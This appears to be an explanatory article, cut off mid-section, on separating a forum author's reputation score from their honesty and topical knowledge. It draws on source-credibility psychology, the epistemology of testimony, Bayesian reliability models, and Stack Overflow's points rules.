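# Separating a User's Reputation from Their Topical Knowledge When Judging Posts

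## What is being judged when we judge an author

Readers of online forums, question-and-answer sites and social networks often decide whether to believe a post by looking at who wrote it. Sites make this easy by showing a points total, a follower count, a badge or the year the author joined beside the post. Some also use this information to choose which posts a visitor sees first. These details indicate an author's standing, which people gain for many reasons, such as writing well, replying quickly, being funny or having been around for ten years. Only some of these reasons bear on whether the author is right about the question at hand. Psychologists and philosophers who study how people learn from one another usually ask separately whether a speaker knows the subject and whether the speaker is honest about it. The speaker's reputation in a community is distinct from both.

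Suppose a member of a photography forum asks whether she can deduct the price of a new camera from her income tax, and four people reply. Ana is a photographer with 40,000 points, earned over years of answering questions about lenses and lighting. She is honest but has no training in tax. Ben is an honest accountant who has posted twelve times. Cleo is also an accountant, but a firm pays her to sell a tax scheme. Dev opened an account this morning and has no history.

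Suppose the correct answer is "in part", because the law where the asker lives lets her deduct only the share of the price that matches her paid work. Ana says the asker can deduct all of it, because Ana always has and nobody ever objected. Ben says she can deduct part of it. Cleo says she can deduct all of it if she buys through the scheme. Dev says in one line that she can deduct part of it, and gives no reason.

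### The terms

Everyday English uses the words for all this loosely, and several of them pass for synonyms.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Reliability | the probability that what an author says on a given question is true |
| Trustworthiness, or sincerity | the author's disposition to say what they believe and not to mislead |
| Topical knowledge, expertise or competence | the author's ability to get questions on one particular subject right |
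| Reputation | what a community thinks of an author, whatever the grounds |
| Reputation score | a number that a site computes for a user, usually from votes summed over all subjects |
| Popularity | the amount of attention and approval that a post or author receives |
| Authority | the standing of someone to whom others defer on a subject |
| Credibility | how believable a reader finds a post or author |
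| Correctness | whether a post's claims are true, on some check other than votes |

Ana has a good reputation, and she is popular and honest. She also has topical knowledge of cameras, so other members rightly defer to her on that subject. Her tax answer is wrong, though she sincerely believes it. If readers defer to her on tax because she knows about cameras, she has authority on tax without knowing anything about it.

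Ben knows the answer and states it plainly, but hardly anyone on the forum has heard of him. If his profile mentions his profession, a few readers may defer to him for that reason alone, which would give him some authority without popularity. He could also gain popularity without authority if, for example, he posted a joke about deducting his cat and it got three hundred votes, since nobody would take it as tax advice.

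Cleo may know as much about tax as Ben. Her wrong answer is deliberate, and it may well be the most believable post in the thread, since she can quote the relevant rules and write like a professional. She could also have a reputation without being popular, if the regulars have met her before and warn each other about her.

Dev's post is correct, but that doesn't establish how much Dev knows about tax. Dev might be a tax inspector or might have guessed.

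Unlike the other items on the list, credibility is something the reader assigns, and a reader can assign too much or too little. *Norms of Credibility* (2018) explains that a speaker suffers a credibility deficit when a hearer gives her less credibility than the evidence that she is offering the truth would support. Ben suffers one if readers know his profession but still pass over him because of the small number next to his name. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who made the term well known, was most concerned with deficits that come from prejudice against a social group, which she called testimonial injustice. Ben's deficit doesn't come from such prejudice, but it has the same effect, because readers who should listen to him do not.

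### Where the split between knowing and telling comes from

The idea appears in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which traces false statements and bad advice to three causes. Some speakers lack good sense and form a false opinion. Others form a true opinion but, out of bad character, do not say what they think. A third group are sensible and upright but bear their listeners no goodwill, so they may not recommend what they know to be best. Ana is an example of the first cause and Cleo of the second. Ben would be an example of the third if the asker annoyed him and he kept quiet about a form she needed. However, Aristotle was advising orators and was writing about credibility, meaning how a speaker comes to be thought sensible, good and friendly.

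The psychologists Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles, each with the name of a writer or periodical at the end. They kept the text the same but varied the names. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and that of *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, in others. The students gave their opinions on the topics five days before reading and again straight after. Among the 61 students who attended every session, articles under a high-credibility name produced a net shift of opinion towards the article's conclusion in 23.0 per cent of cases, compared with 6.6 per cent for articles under a low-credibility name. The students learned the facts about equally well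 from both, getting 3.36 out of four quiz questions right for high-credibility names and 3.26 for low-credibility names.

Each article also had two versions that drew opposite conclusions from essentially the same facts, and either version could appear under either name. The persuasive names therefore influenced students because they were credible, not because they appeared on more accurate articles.

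The experiment did not keep knowledge apart from honesty. Students rated every source on a single scale from "very trustworthy" to "very untrustworthy", and the low-credibility sources were a mixed lot. A student might well have marked down *Pravda* for its motives. On the future of cinemas the low-credibility source was a movie-gossip columnist, set against *Fortune* magazine, and there the likelier complaint is that she knew little about the business. One scale records both complaints as the same answer. (On that topic the columnist in fact moved slightly more opinion than *Fortune* did, 16.7 per cent against 12.9, with about thirty readers each.)

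Two years later Carl Hovland, now with Irving Janis and Harold Kelley, separated the two complaints in *Communication and Persuasion*. According to the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Psychology's *Persuasive Communication* (2022), research on persuasion might not exist without that book, and researchers are still examining its propositions. Mualla's *Message Variation and Source Credibility in Advertising* (1986) quotes its definitions of two qualities that can make a person believable. Expertness is the extent to which an audience perceives a communicator "to be a source of valid assertions". Trustworthiness is the audience's confidence in the communicator's intent to pass on the assertions he considers most valid.

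Both definitions describe perceptions, which an author can influence directly. Mualla reports an experiment in which Walster and colleagues found that a speaker seemed more trustworthy when arguing against his own interests. They concluded that advertisers might gain trust by admitting small faults in their products. Cleo could do the same by conceding that her scheme involves tedious paperwork. Audiences also don't separate their impressions as neatly as the theory does. *Dimensions for Evaluating the Acceptability of Message Sources* (Berlo, Lemert and Mertz, 1969) identifies three criteria that receivers use: Safety, Qualification and Dynamism. Qualification is close to expertise. Safety includes how friendly and unselfish the speaker seems as well as how honest, so a warm manner can earn an author some of the credit that belongs to honesty.

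Philosophers reached the same division by asking when a hearer is justified in believing what someone tells her. In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) looked for the weakest fact about a speaker that would justify a hearer in moving from "she said that P" to "P". Fricker rejected the obvious candidate, the bare conditional "if she says that P, then P", because it holds of any speaker whenever P is true. A reader who already knew the tax rule could confirm that the conditional holds of Dev without learning anything about Dev.

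Under her final definition, a speaker is trustworthy with respect to an utterance if the utterance is sincere and the speaker is competent on that point, meaning that if the speaker sincerely asserted it on that occasion, it would be true. Ana is sincere but not competent. Cleo is insincere but may well be competent, since she would sincerely recommend the full deduction only if the law allowed it. If Dev was guessing, Dev was not competent even though the post turned out to be true, because a sincere guess could as easily have been false.

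Fricker's "trustworthy" covers both parts, while the psychologists use the word for intent only. Ana is trustworthy on tax in their sense but not in Fricker's. The narrower sense is more useful for distinguishing Ana from Cleo, and "reliability" can refer to both parts together, as a matter of degree.

The two parts also differ in what a hearer may take for granted. Fricker holds that a hearer may presume sincerity as long as she stays alert for signs of insincerity. The hearer may presume competence only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, she needs specific knowledge of the speaker's talents and circumstances. Tax is one of those other subjects, so on this view the asker may assume that Dev means what the post says, but not that Dev is right.

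Fricker thinks that insincerity very often shows in a speaker's manner, so that a watchful hearer will catch it. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) raises the good objection that, according to research on lie detection, watching speakers in this way works no better than trusting them blindly. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) reviews similar evidence that people are poor at detecting lies from behaviour, even after training and even when the liar is three years old. Forum readers also can't see a poster's face or hear their voice, so readers of the tax thread will learn more about Cleo's honesty from finding out who pays her than from her tone.

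The objection concerns how well anyone can judge sincerity. It doesn't challenge the division between sincerity and competence, which people on both sides of the argument use. *Deception detection research*, which critically examines Fricker's reliance on folk psychology, still starts from the premise that learning from another person depends mostly on whether the message is sincere and competent. Sperber and colleagues require a reliable informant to be competent and benevolent. In psychology, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, call expertise and trustworthiness "orthogonal", meaning that a person can be high on one and low on the other. They describe a carpenter who knows wood and has surplus stock to sell, which is Cleo's position. Models that combine expertise and trustworthiness into a single probability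 build on this separation.

Writers disagree more about whether dishonesty or honest error is the greater danger. Sperber and colleagues worry mainly about other people's interests and honesty, because others are mistaken no more often than we are. That reasoning is weaker for a subject that few people know. Photographers discussing tax may be mistaken no more often than we are and still be mistaken often, and honest error like Ana's is probably the more common source of bad answers there. Fricker adds that honest error is harder to spot than insincerity.

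### Trust has three places

"I trust Ana" leaves out what Ana is trusted about. The fuller form is "A trusts B about X", which relates a person who trusts, a person who is trusted, and a subject. Philosophers call this three-place trust, though versions differ in what fills the third place. Annette Baier wrote in 1986 of A trusting B with a valued item C, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*. Her Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, connect this to the division between knowing and telling by describing trust as including a belief, usually implicit, in the other person's goodwill and competence.

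The topic mostly affects competence. The asker can trust Ana about shutter speeds but has no grounds to trust her about depreciation. Honesty depends on other things. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whose word on Japanese prints is generally reliable, but less so when she has one to sell. They conclude that trust should depend on the topic, the audience and the circumstances, which strictly gives it more than three places. The extra places matter for Cleo, who might give excellent advice to her sister about cameras and tax, and to the forum about office furniture if the scheme does not cover it.

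Authority is also specific to a subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes trusting a speaker's word as ascribing authority to the speaker within the limits of the competence one presumes they have. A reader who presumes no limits therefore treats Ana as an authority on every subject.

Philosophers disagree about whether the three-place form is the basic one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* lists two-place versus three-place trust among the questions they still debate, and some hold that plain "A trusts B" comes first, as it seems to between old friends. They may be right about friendship, but the asker in the tax thread has a question about a particular subject, whether or not her trust is limited to one. Ana's points total takes no account of the subject or the person asking.

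### The case for trusting good people on everything

Many readers will feel that this distinction is too fine. Ana has been careful and decent for years, and surely that counts for something on any topic. Mualla quotes Aristotle making the same point: "We believe good men more fully and more readily than others."

Sperber and colleagues defend the intuition that some people are generally more trustworthy than others. Misleading people benefits the deceiver in the short run but harms them in the long run if they keep meeting the same people. Individuals weigh present against future benefits differently, so some will choose to be consistently trustworthy and will want others to know it. If so, a general judgement that one person is more trustworthy than another "might not be baseless". General judgements also take less mental effort than fitting trust to every topic and occasion, which people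 are often unwilling to do.

Care is a habit, so it could also plausibly carry over when an author moves from one topic to another, such as from lenses to tax. A careful author looks things up and says nothing when unsure. Fricker's definition of competence allows for this, because she deliberately ties competence to what a speaker would sincerely assert, not to everything the speaker believes. Someone with shaky beliefs who speaks only when confident for good reason can therefore count as competent on whatever she does say.

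Two things weaken the case. First, much social psychology suggests that situations shape behaviour more than character does, so "she is generally trustworthy" may be the familiar mistake of explaining conduct by disposition, as Sperber and colleagues acknowledge. Second, people form such judgements on very little evidence. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which participants rated the trustworthiness of faces after a tenth of a second, and those ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. The correlation shows that first impressions persist, but it doesn't measure their accuracy.

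The other weakness matters more in the tax thread. Care protects an author from error only where she can tell that she might be wrong, and Ana cannot. She has deducted every camera she ever bought and no one has complained, so she sees nothing to look up. Because she is honest, the asker hears what she really thinks. That is a fair reason to prefer her answer to that of an equally untrained member who cares less, but not to Ben's.

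## Why honesty and knowledge need separate estimates

The asker in the tax thread has four answers and knows something about each author. She has to use that to estimate how likely each answer is to be true. A small model with invented numbers shows how honesty and knowledge combine in that estimate.

### Honesty times knowledge

Suppose a question has one true answer and one false answer. An author believes the true answer with probability b, which represents topical knowledge and is 0.5 for someone who is guessing. The author states what they believe with probability s, which represents sincerity, and otherwise states the opposite.

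A post can come out true in two ways. Either the author believes the truth and says it, which has probability sb, or the author believes the falsehood and states its opposite, which has probability (1 − s)(1 − b). Reliability, q, is the sum:

q = sb + (1 − s)(1 − b)

Rearranging gives

q = 1/2 + 2(s − 1/2)(b − 1/2)

In this form, reliability is one half plus a correction, which multiplies the distance of the author's honesty from one half by the distance of their knowledge from one half. If either distance is zero, the post is no more reliable than a coin toss, even if the author scores highly on the other measure.

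| Author | Sincerity (s) | Knowledge of tax (b) | Average of the two | Reliability (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.545 |
| Ben | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.86 |
| Cleo | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Dev | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Dev's scores are what the asker might assume about any newcomer. Ana's two scores have a higher average than Dev's, but Dev is slightly more reliable. An author who scored 0.75 on both would have the same average as Ana but a reliability of 0.625. Averaging lets extra honesty make up for missing knowledge, which the formula doesn't allow.

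The formula also shows which facts about an author are worth finding out. If the asker learned that Ana is perfectly sincere, raising s from 0.95 to 1, her reliability would rise by 0.005. If her knowledge rose by the same 0.05, her reliability would rise by 0.045, nine times as much. Further evidence of Ana's sincerity would therefore barely change the reliability of her tax answer. More knowledge would make Cleo less reliable. If she knew tax perfectly, her reliability would fall from 0.34 to 0.30. If she knew nothing about it, her reliability would rise to 0.5, because she could no longer steer readers away from the truth.

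Authors can have the same reliability for different reasons. An accountant who knows as much as Ben but says what she believes only 57.5 per cent of the time has a reliability of 0.56, like Dev. The asker can treat the two alike on this question. But on another tax question, where the accountant has nothing to sell, her sincerity might be as high as Ben's, which would raise her reliability to 0.86, while Dev's would stay at 0.56. The asker could not predict this difference from the 0.56 figures alone.

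The model is too simple in several ways. The tax question has at least three possible answers ("all", "in part" and "none"), so an author who lies about a false belief may state a different falsehood. Sincerity and knowledge may not be independent either, because people who know little often keep quiet and people selling tax schemes tend to be accountants. And b can fall below one half where a mistake is widespread. If most photographers share Ana's habit and her b is 0.4, her reliability is 0.41, and her honesty lowers it.

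The most important simplification is that Cleo states the opposite of her beliefs 70 per cent of the time. If she really did, an asker could believe the reverse of her post and be right 66 per cent of the time, which is more often than by believing Ana. But salespeople slant their claims in one direction. Cleo will recommend the scheme whether or not it works, so her post is uninformative and reversing it gains nothing.

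### Correcting for a slant

*Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) reports experiments on how people allow for a source's bias. The researchers asked 121 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to price hypothetical used cars. The students might see a car's "blue book" value, a standard price for its make, age and mileage, and estimates from people who had spent half an hour inspecting and driving it. The researchers varied how much each estimator knew, from an ordinary driver to an expert mechanic, and whether the estimator was a friend of the buyer, the seller or neither.

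Birnbaum and Stegner compare expertise to the slope of a line and bias to its intercept. A mechanic's estimates rise and fall with the cars' true values even if every estimate is fifty dollars too high.

They tested three accounts of what a judge might do with a biased estimate. The judge might work out a price and then adjust it by a fixed amount, in which case the estimator's expertise should not change the effect of bias. The judge might treat the bias as one more piece of information to average in, so that a weightier estimate would dilute it. Or the judge might correct the estimate before weighing it:

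price = [w₀S + w₁B + w₂(E + c)] / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

Here S is the price the judge would guess with no information, B is the blue book value, E is the estimate, c is the correction for bias, and the w's are weights. Expertise multiplies the whole bracket, including the correction, so greater expertise should magnify the effect of bias.

The students' prices fitted correction before weighing, in which people adjust an estimate for the estimator's bias and then weight it by the estimator's expertise. The researchers made four comparisons for each of the 70 students who named a fair price. Two tested whether an estimator's bias mattered more when that estimator was more expert, and two tested whether it mattered less when a second estimator of the same car was more expert. Of the 280 comparisons, 206 came out as correction before weighing predicts. Only two students showed the pattern expected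 if they had averaged in the bias as a separate piece of information. In the fitted model, a $500 estimate counted as $502 from a neutral inspector, $459 from a friend of the seller and $538 from a friend of the buyer. For a car with a blue book value of $550 and a single estimate of $700, those values imply that getting the estimate from the buyer's friend instead of the seller's friend would raise the price by about $54 if the friends are mechanics and about $29 if they are ordinary drivers.

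The same is true in the formula for q, where a change in s alters q in proportion to 2b − 1. Honesty therefore matters most in the authors who know most, and finding out who pays Cleo is a better use of the asker's time than finding out who pays Dev.

Students also gave a mechanic's estimate less weight when the mechanic was biased. With the blue book's weight fixed at 1, a neutral mechanic's estimate had a weight of 4.33, and one from a mechanic friendly with the seller had a weight of 2.77. Students gave more weight to estimates that favored their own side, which meant low ones if they were pricing for the buyer and high ones if they were pricing for the seller. The asker is not neutral either, since they would like to deduct the whole camera.

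These experiments show how people combine information about a source, but they can't show whether people do it accurately, because the cars did not exist. The researchers also told the students who was a friend of whom, which forum readers have to find out for themselves.

### A network with two inputs

In *The appeal to expert opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) treated expertise and trustworthiness as separate variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram of what influences what together with the probabilities that link the parts. In their network, what a source says depends on whether the claim is true and on the source's expertise and trustworthiness. In two experiments, participants rated how convincing a claim was after an expert had backed it, and their ratings were broadly consistent with the network's predictions.

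In a later application to politics, *Trump supported it?!*, Madsen (2016) recruited 252 American voters online in the summer of 2015. The voters rated five presidential candidates for trustworthiness and political expertise. They also estimated, separately, how likely various kinds of source would be to support a good policy and a bad one. Then they read that a candidate had publicly supported or attacked an unnamed policy, and estimated how likely the policy was to be good.

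The network models a reader who is unsure what kind of source she faces. If P(E) is her probability that the source is an expert and P(T) her probability that the source is trustworthy, then the source is a trustworthy expert with probability P(E)P(T), a trustworthy non-expert with probability (1 − P(E))P(T), and so on for the two untrustworthy kinds. She weights each kind's chance of backing a good policy by these probabilities and adds the results, then does the same for a bad policy. She compares the two totals using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

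The table gives the voters' average estimates, in per cent. Its last two columns show how strongly a reader who started at 50 per cent should believe in the policy after a source of that kind supports it. The first of these columns uses the voters' estimates, and the second uses the s and b model, with s set to 1 or 0 and b set to 1 or 0.5.

| Kind of source | Backs a good policy | Backs a bad policy | Belief, voters' estimates | Belief, s and b model |
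|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy expert | 80 | 23 | 78 | 100 |
| Trustworthy non-expert | 58 | 42 | 58 | 50 |
| Untrustworthy expert | 35 | 60 | 37 | 0 |
| Untrustworthy non-expert | 18 | 71 | 20 | 50 |

In the formula, a liar who knows nothing is harmless, because he can't avoid a truth he doesn't know, but the voters thought such a person the worst of all. They may have had incompetent and crooked politicians in mind, and backing a policy is not quite the same as stating a fact. They also seem to have simply added ignorance and dishonesty together. A reader who does that with people who post on a forum will underrate the danger of Cleo, whose only fault is dishonesty.

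The network predicted the voters' average beliefs well, accounting for 82 per cent of the variation (an R² of 0.824), though there were only ten averages, two for each of five candidates (one supporting a policy and one attacking it). Donald Trump's average ratings were 18 out of 100 for trustworthiness and 20 for expertise. From these, the network predicts a belief of about 31 per cent in a policy he supports, and the voters' average was 31.39. It did worse on individual voters, accounting for 46 per cent of the variation when a candidate supported the policy and 32 per cent when a candidate attacked it. Some of the unexplained variation is noise, since Madsen kept people who had answered 50 to everything, and some reflects things the network leaves out. For example, men and women gave Hillary Clinton similar ratings but reacted differently to her endorsement.

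Even people who use this network sometimes combine its two inputs into one score. Madsen and Pilditch (2018), in *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, simulated an election with 10,000 voters who revise their beliefs by the network. One of the campaigns chooses whom to contact partly by a credibility score, the average of a voter's trustworthiness and expertise ratings, which must be at least 0.5. A voter who rates the candidate 0.9 for trustworthiness and 0.1 for expertise has a score of 0.5, and so does a voter with the opposite ratings. If both begin undecided, the network moves the first voter, who finds the candidate honest but ignorant, up to about 0.57. It moves the second, who finds the candidate expert but dishonest, down to about 0.4, so contacting that voter would reduce their support for the candidate.

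Asking readers to score authors on both honesty and knowledge will not be enough, because both scores may reflect a single impression. In *Modelling Political Source Credibility of Election Candidates in the USA*, Madsen asked 243 American voters about the trustworthiness and expertise of election candidates in general. The ratings overlapped so much that expertise added little to the prediction of credibility once trustworthiness was included. Part of the overlap comes from the questionnaire, which counted "capability" as a component of trustworthiness. Still, a reader who forms one warm impression of Ana and reports it twice has not made two estimates, so the two scores need to rest on different evidence.

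The philosopher Douglas Walton listed six questions to put to anyone who appeals to an expert, but they involve only two qualities of the source. Madsen (2013), in *Prolegomena to a Theory and Model of Verbal Persuasion*, puts two of them under expertise: whether the source is an expert, and whether that expertise is in the right field. Whether the source is personally reliable comes under trustworthiness. What exactly the source asserted, and on what evidence, are questions about the message, and agreement with other experts is a supplementary matter. Madsen objects that the list never mentions motive, which is the first thing to ask about Cleo.

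### Judging the author by whether you agree

A reader who uses the network already has estimates of the source's qualities, but the asker has none for Dev, whose account is a few hours old. Philosophers have proposed ways to use a single message to revise beliefs about the claim and the source at the same time. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two most prominent ones. Both describe the source by reliability alone, without dividing it into honesty and knowledge.

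Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) allow for two sorts of source. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one is a randomiser, who affirms the claim with probability a whether or not it is true, and the usual choice for a is one half. Let h be the reader's probability that the claim is true and r her probability that the source is reliable. When the source affirms the claim, Bayes' rule gives

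new h = h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

new r = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

The numerator for h covers the case where the claim is true and either a reliable source affirms it or a randomiser does so by chance. The denominator adds a term for the case where the claim is false and only a randomiser would affirm it.

The equation for r implies that trust in the source rises when h is greater than a and falls when h is smaller. If a is one half, the reader's trust in a source rises whenever it tells her something she already thought more likely than not.

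Suppose a friend has told the asker that the whole price is deductible. She starts with a probability of 0.8 for "all" and 0.2 for "in part", and she has no view of Ana or Dev, so she gives each an r of 0.5. If she reads Dev's post, her probability for "in part" rises from 0.20 to 0.43 and her trust in Dev falls from 0.50 to 0.29. If she reads Ana's post instead, her probability for "all" rises from 0.80 to 0.92 and her trust in Ana rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Dev is right and Ana is wrong, so her trust moves in the wrong direction in both cases, even though she follows the rules of probability.

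With a at one half, the chance that a source's report is true is 1/2 + r/2, which can't fall below one half. No value of r describes an author like Cleo at 0.34. Erik Olsson (2011) removed that restriction by letting reliability take any value x from 0 to 1, where 0 is a systematic liar, 0.5 a randomiser and 1 someone who is always right. The reader spreads her probability over these values in a distribution τ(x) with mean M. After the source affirms the claim,

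new h = Mh / [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)]

new τ(x) = τ(x) × [xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)] / [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)]

Here x has the same meaning as q in the s and b model, and M is the reader's best guess at x. When M is below one half, an affirmation lowers the reader's belief in the claim. Merdes and colleagues find this troubling, because a reader with firm initial opinions can come to see an honest opponent as a liar and then count the opponent's statements as evidence for the opposite. In the tax thread, the effect of disagreement is milder but in the same direction as before. If the asker starts with the moderately trusting distribution from Merdes and colleagues' simulations, which has a mean of 0.67, Dev's post lowers that mean to 0.58 and Ana's raises it to 0.72.

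Psychologists call this expectation-based updating, and people do seem to do it. In an experiment by Madsen and colleagues, participants lowered their opinion of a source who asserted something unlikely, then raised it again as independent sources backed the same claim. In the tax thread, Ben's agreement would raise the asker's trust in Dev from 0.29 back to 0.46. Updating this way is sensible for someone whose existing beliefs are mostly right. For example, it is reasonable to trust a stranger less after they tell you that the moon landings never happened.

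The danger is that the reader's judgment of the source depends entirely on what the reader already believes. A reader with no opinion (h at one half) learns nothing about the source from one post under either model, and a reader with a wrong opinion draws the wrong conclusion about the source.

The problem gets worse when one author posts repeatedly and the reader updates after each post. Suppose the asker has no opinion about the deduction and trusts Cleo at the same moderate 0.67. Cleo's first post raises the asker's probability for "all" to 0.67 and leaves her trust in Cleo unchanged. When Cleo repeats the claim, the asker's probability for "all" rises to 0.80, and her trust in Cleo rises to 0.70 because the second post agrees with a belief that the first one created.

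A strictly correct Bayesian would avoid this problem by going back to her original estimates after each post and reconsidering all the posts together, so their order would not matter. Merdes and colleagues point out that this is hardly practical for real people, who can't foresee every report they will get and don't remember all the old ones. The method also has odd results. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an author who says "all" on Monday and "in part" on Tuesday has contradicted themselves, so they must be a randomiser and the reader should ignore both posts. Ana would therefore lose all credit by correcting her mistake. Merdes and colleagues also argue that, on a single claim, the reader's revised trust never affects her belief about the claim, which depends only on her initial trust.

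They then tested post-by-post updating in a simulation. In each run, an artificial reader received ten reports on one claim from one source. The source's true reliability and the share of runs in which the claim was true each ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and the researchers ran each of the 441 combinations a thousand times. They compared readers who updated using each model with a reader who gave every source a fixed trust of 0.66.

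Both kinds of updating reader ended up about as accurate as the one who never updated. None of them handled sources whose true reliability was below one half well, although Olsson's model can represent such sources. They began with mild trust, so they took a liar's consistency as a good sign. Telling the readers in advance how often claims of this sort were true helped Olsson's reader estimate the source's reliability, at least when such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, but it improved the accuracy of the reader's beliefs comparatively little. When a good source made such one-sided claims, the advance information even made Olsson's reader less accurate, because the reader relied so heavily on expectation that the reports had little effect.

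Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves what they call the bootstrapping problem, which is how to accurately estimate a source's reliability from its own reports and one's own uncertain beliefs in order to decide whether to believe those reports. The alternative is outcome-based updating, which compares a source's past reports with what turned out to be true. For example, we know how far to trust a pregnancy test because we eventually find out who was pregnant.

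These results only partly carry over to a forum. Each simulated source addressed one claim ten times, whereas Ana has answered hundreds of different questions. If the questions are separate and on the same subject, the trust a reader gains from one can properly inform the next, and repetition no longer has the effect it had in the simulations. But a reader's judgments still depend on their own opinions, so an asker who is wrong about twenty tax questions will mark Ben down twenty times. A track record becomes useful for estimating b when someone checks earlier answers by some means other than the reader's agreement. Until then, the simulations support assuming that a newcomer like Dev is moderately reliable and keeping that estimate fixed.

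### Inferring knowledge and intent together

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reader who decides that a source is unreliable does not know why. Other models let a listener work out a speaker's knowledge and intent together. Merdes and colleagues cite one, by Patrick Shafto and colleagues (2012), of how children reason about what other people know and intend.

A crude example shows why the asker has to update the two estimates together. Suppose she thinks an author has a 0.5 chance of knowing tax law and, independently, a 0.8 chance of being honest. Suppose also that an honest author who knows the law always gives the right answer, a dishonest author who knows it always gives the wrong one, and an author who doesn't know it is right half the time, honest or not. If she then learns from the tax office that the author's answer was wrong, her probability that the author knows tax law should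 fall from 0.5 to 0.29, and her probability that the author is honest should fall from 0.8 to 0.57. Both fall because either ignorance or dishonesty could explain the error.

Her estimate of the author's honesty now depends on what she learns about the author's training. If the author is a photographer with no training in tax, the probability of honesty returns to 0.8, because ignorance completely explains the mistake. If the author is a qualified accountant, ignorance can't explain it, and the probability of honesty drops to zero. Under less extreme assumptions, it would still drop a long way. Ana and Cleo gave the same wrong answer, but Cleo's credentials, which would count in her favour before the check, count against her after it. A reader who keeps one figure for reliability would mark both women down equally.

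Researchers have also refined what goes into the knowledge estimate. Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues, in *Can a Bayes' Net approach capture intuitive use of sequential testimonies*, modelled witnesses in a legal case. They replaced expertise with access to accurate information, which they kept independent of trustworthiness. Their model fitted people's ratings of guilt well in two studies. Access matters on forums too, since Ben may be an excellent accountant and still be wrong if he practises in a different country from the asker. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme* (2022) builds Walton's questions into a network and proposes drawing on research into what makes experts reliable, so that a reader's estimate of an expert could depend on how experts of that kind perform.

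None of these models can separate honesty from knowledge using only the share of an author's answers that were right, because any fall in b can look like a fall in s in the formula for q. The reader needs evidence that bears on only one of them. Cleo's interest in the scheme helps because it affects some questions and not others. Suppose 86 per cent of her tax answers are right when she has nothing to sell and 34 per cent are right when she does. If her s is 0.95 when she has nothing to sell, the same as Ben's, then the 86 per cent implies a b of 0.90. Her knowledge doesn't change when a sale is possible, so the 34 per cent implies that her s has fallen to 0.30.

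## What a reputation score adds up

The asker in the tax thread needs evidence about each author's honesty and knowledge, and the site shows her their reputation scores. Ana's is 40,000. The events that add to a score determine what it is evidence of.

### How Stack Overflow awards points

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, publishes its rules and its data. The table gives the rules that applied to its March 2017 data.

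| Event | Change in the user's points |
|---|---|
| Someone votes up the user's answer | +10 |
| The asker accepts the user's answer | +15 |
| Someone votes up the user's question | +5 (+10 since November 2019) |
| The user accepts an answer to their own question | +2 |
| The site accepts an edit the user suggested | +2, up to 1,000 in all |
| The user's answer wins a bounty, which is points another user has put up as a prize | + the amount of the bounty |
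| The user links an account from a sister site | +100 |
| Someone votes down the user's question or answer | −2 |
| The user votes down someone else's answer | −1 |
| The user offers a bounty | − the amount of the bounty |
| One of the user's posts collects six flags as spam or offensive | −100 |

Stack Overflow has twice changed how many points an upvote on a question earns. When the site opened in 2008, a question upvote earned ten points, the same as an answer upvote. In 2010 the company announced a cut to five, arguing that answers "have more intrinsic value than questions" (*Important Reputation Rule Changes*). In 2019 it announced a return to ten, arguing that writing a good question takes skill too (*We're Rewarding the Question Askers*). Both changes applied to old votes as well as new ones, and the company expected the second to raise the scores of about 2.4 million people without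 their having to post anything.

Jiang (2025), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, gives the same ten points for an upvote and 15 for an accepted answer, but says users lose two points rather than one for casting a downvote. Stack Overflow's *The Great Reputation Recalc Begins* (2010) sets a daily limit of 200 points, with accepted answers and bounties exempt.

No subject appears in the table. Every question has tags, such as "python" or "css", so the site has this information, but the total combines votes from all tags. According to Stack Overflow (2026), the site opened opinion-based questions to all users in February 2026. If votes on answers to them earn points in the usual way, scores will also include approval of opinions, many of which nobody could check.

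### Many easy answers and a few hard ones

Suppose Gita answers 1,000 beginners' questions and each answer gets one upvote. Hugo answers 20 hard questions and each answer gets 15.

Gita: 1,000 × 1 × 10 = 10,000 points

Hugo: 20 × 15 × 10 = 3,000 points

Gita's score is more than three times Hugo's, although readers gave each of Hugo's answers fifteen times as many votes as each of Gita's. If every asker also accepts the answer, the gap widens to 25,000 against 3,300. Gita has done the site a lot of good, and the score reflects that. But a reader with a hard question who sees only the two totals will pick Gita when Hugo would be the better choice.

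Fifteen votes per answer is also a generous assumption for Hugo. Votes depend on how many people had the same problem as well as on how good the answer was, and a hard question often interests few people. If only two readers vote for each of Hugo's answers, his total is 400 points.

The daily limit also distorts the total. An answer that gets 300 upvotes in one day earns 200 points, but one that gets 300 over a year can earn 3,000.

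### Where high scores come from

*Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?* (Wang, German and colleagues, 2021) used the March 2017 data to trace where users' points came from. The study covered 93,053 users who had at least 1,000 points and had been registered for more than a year.

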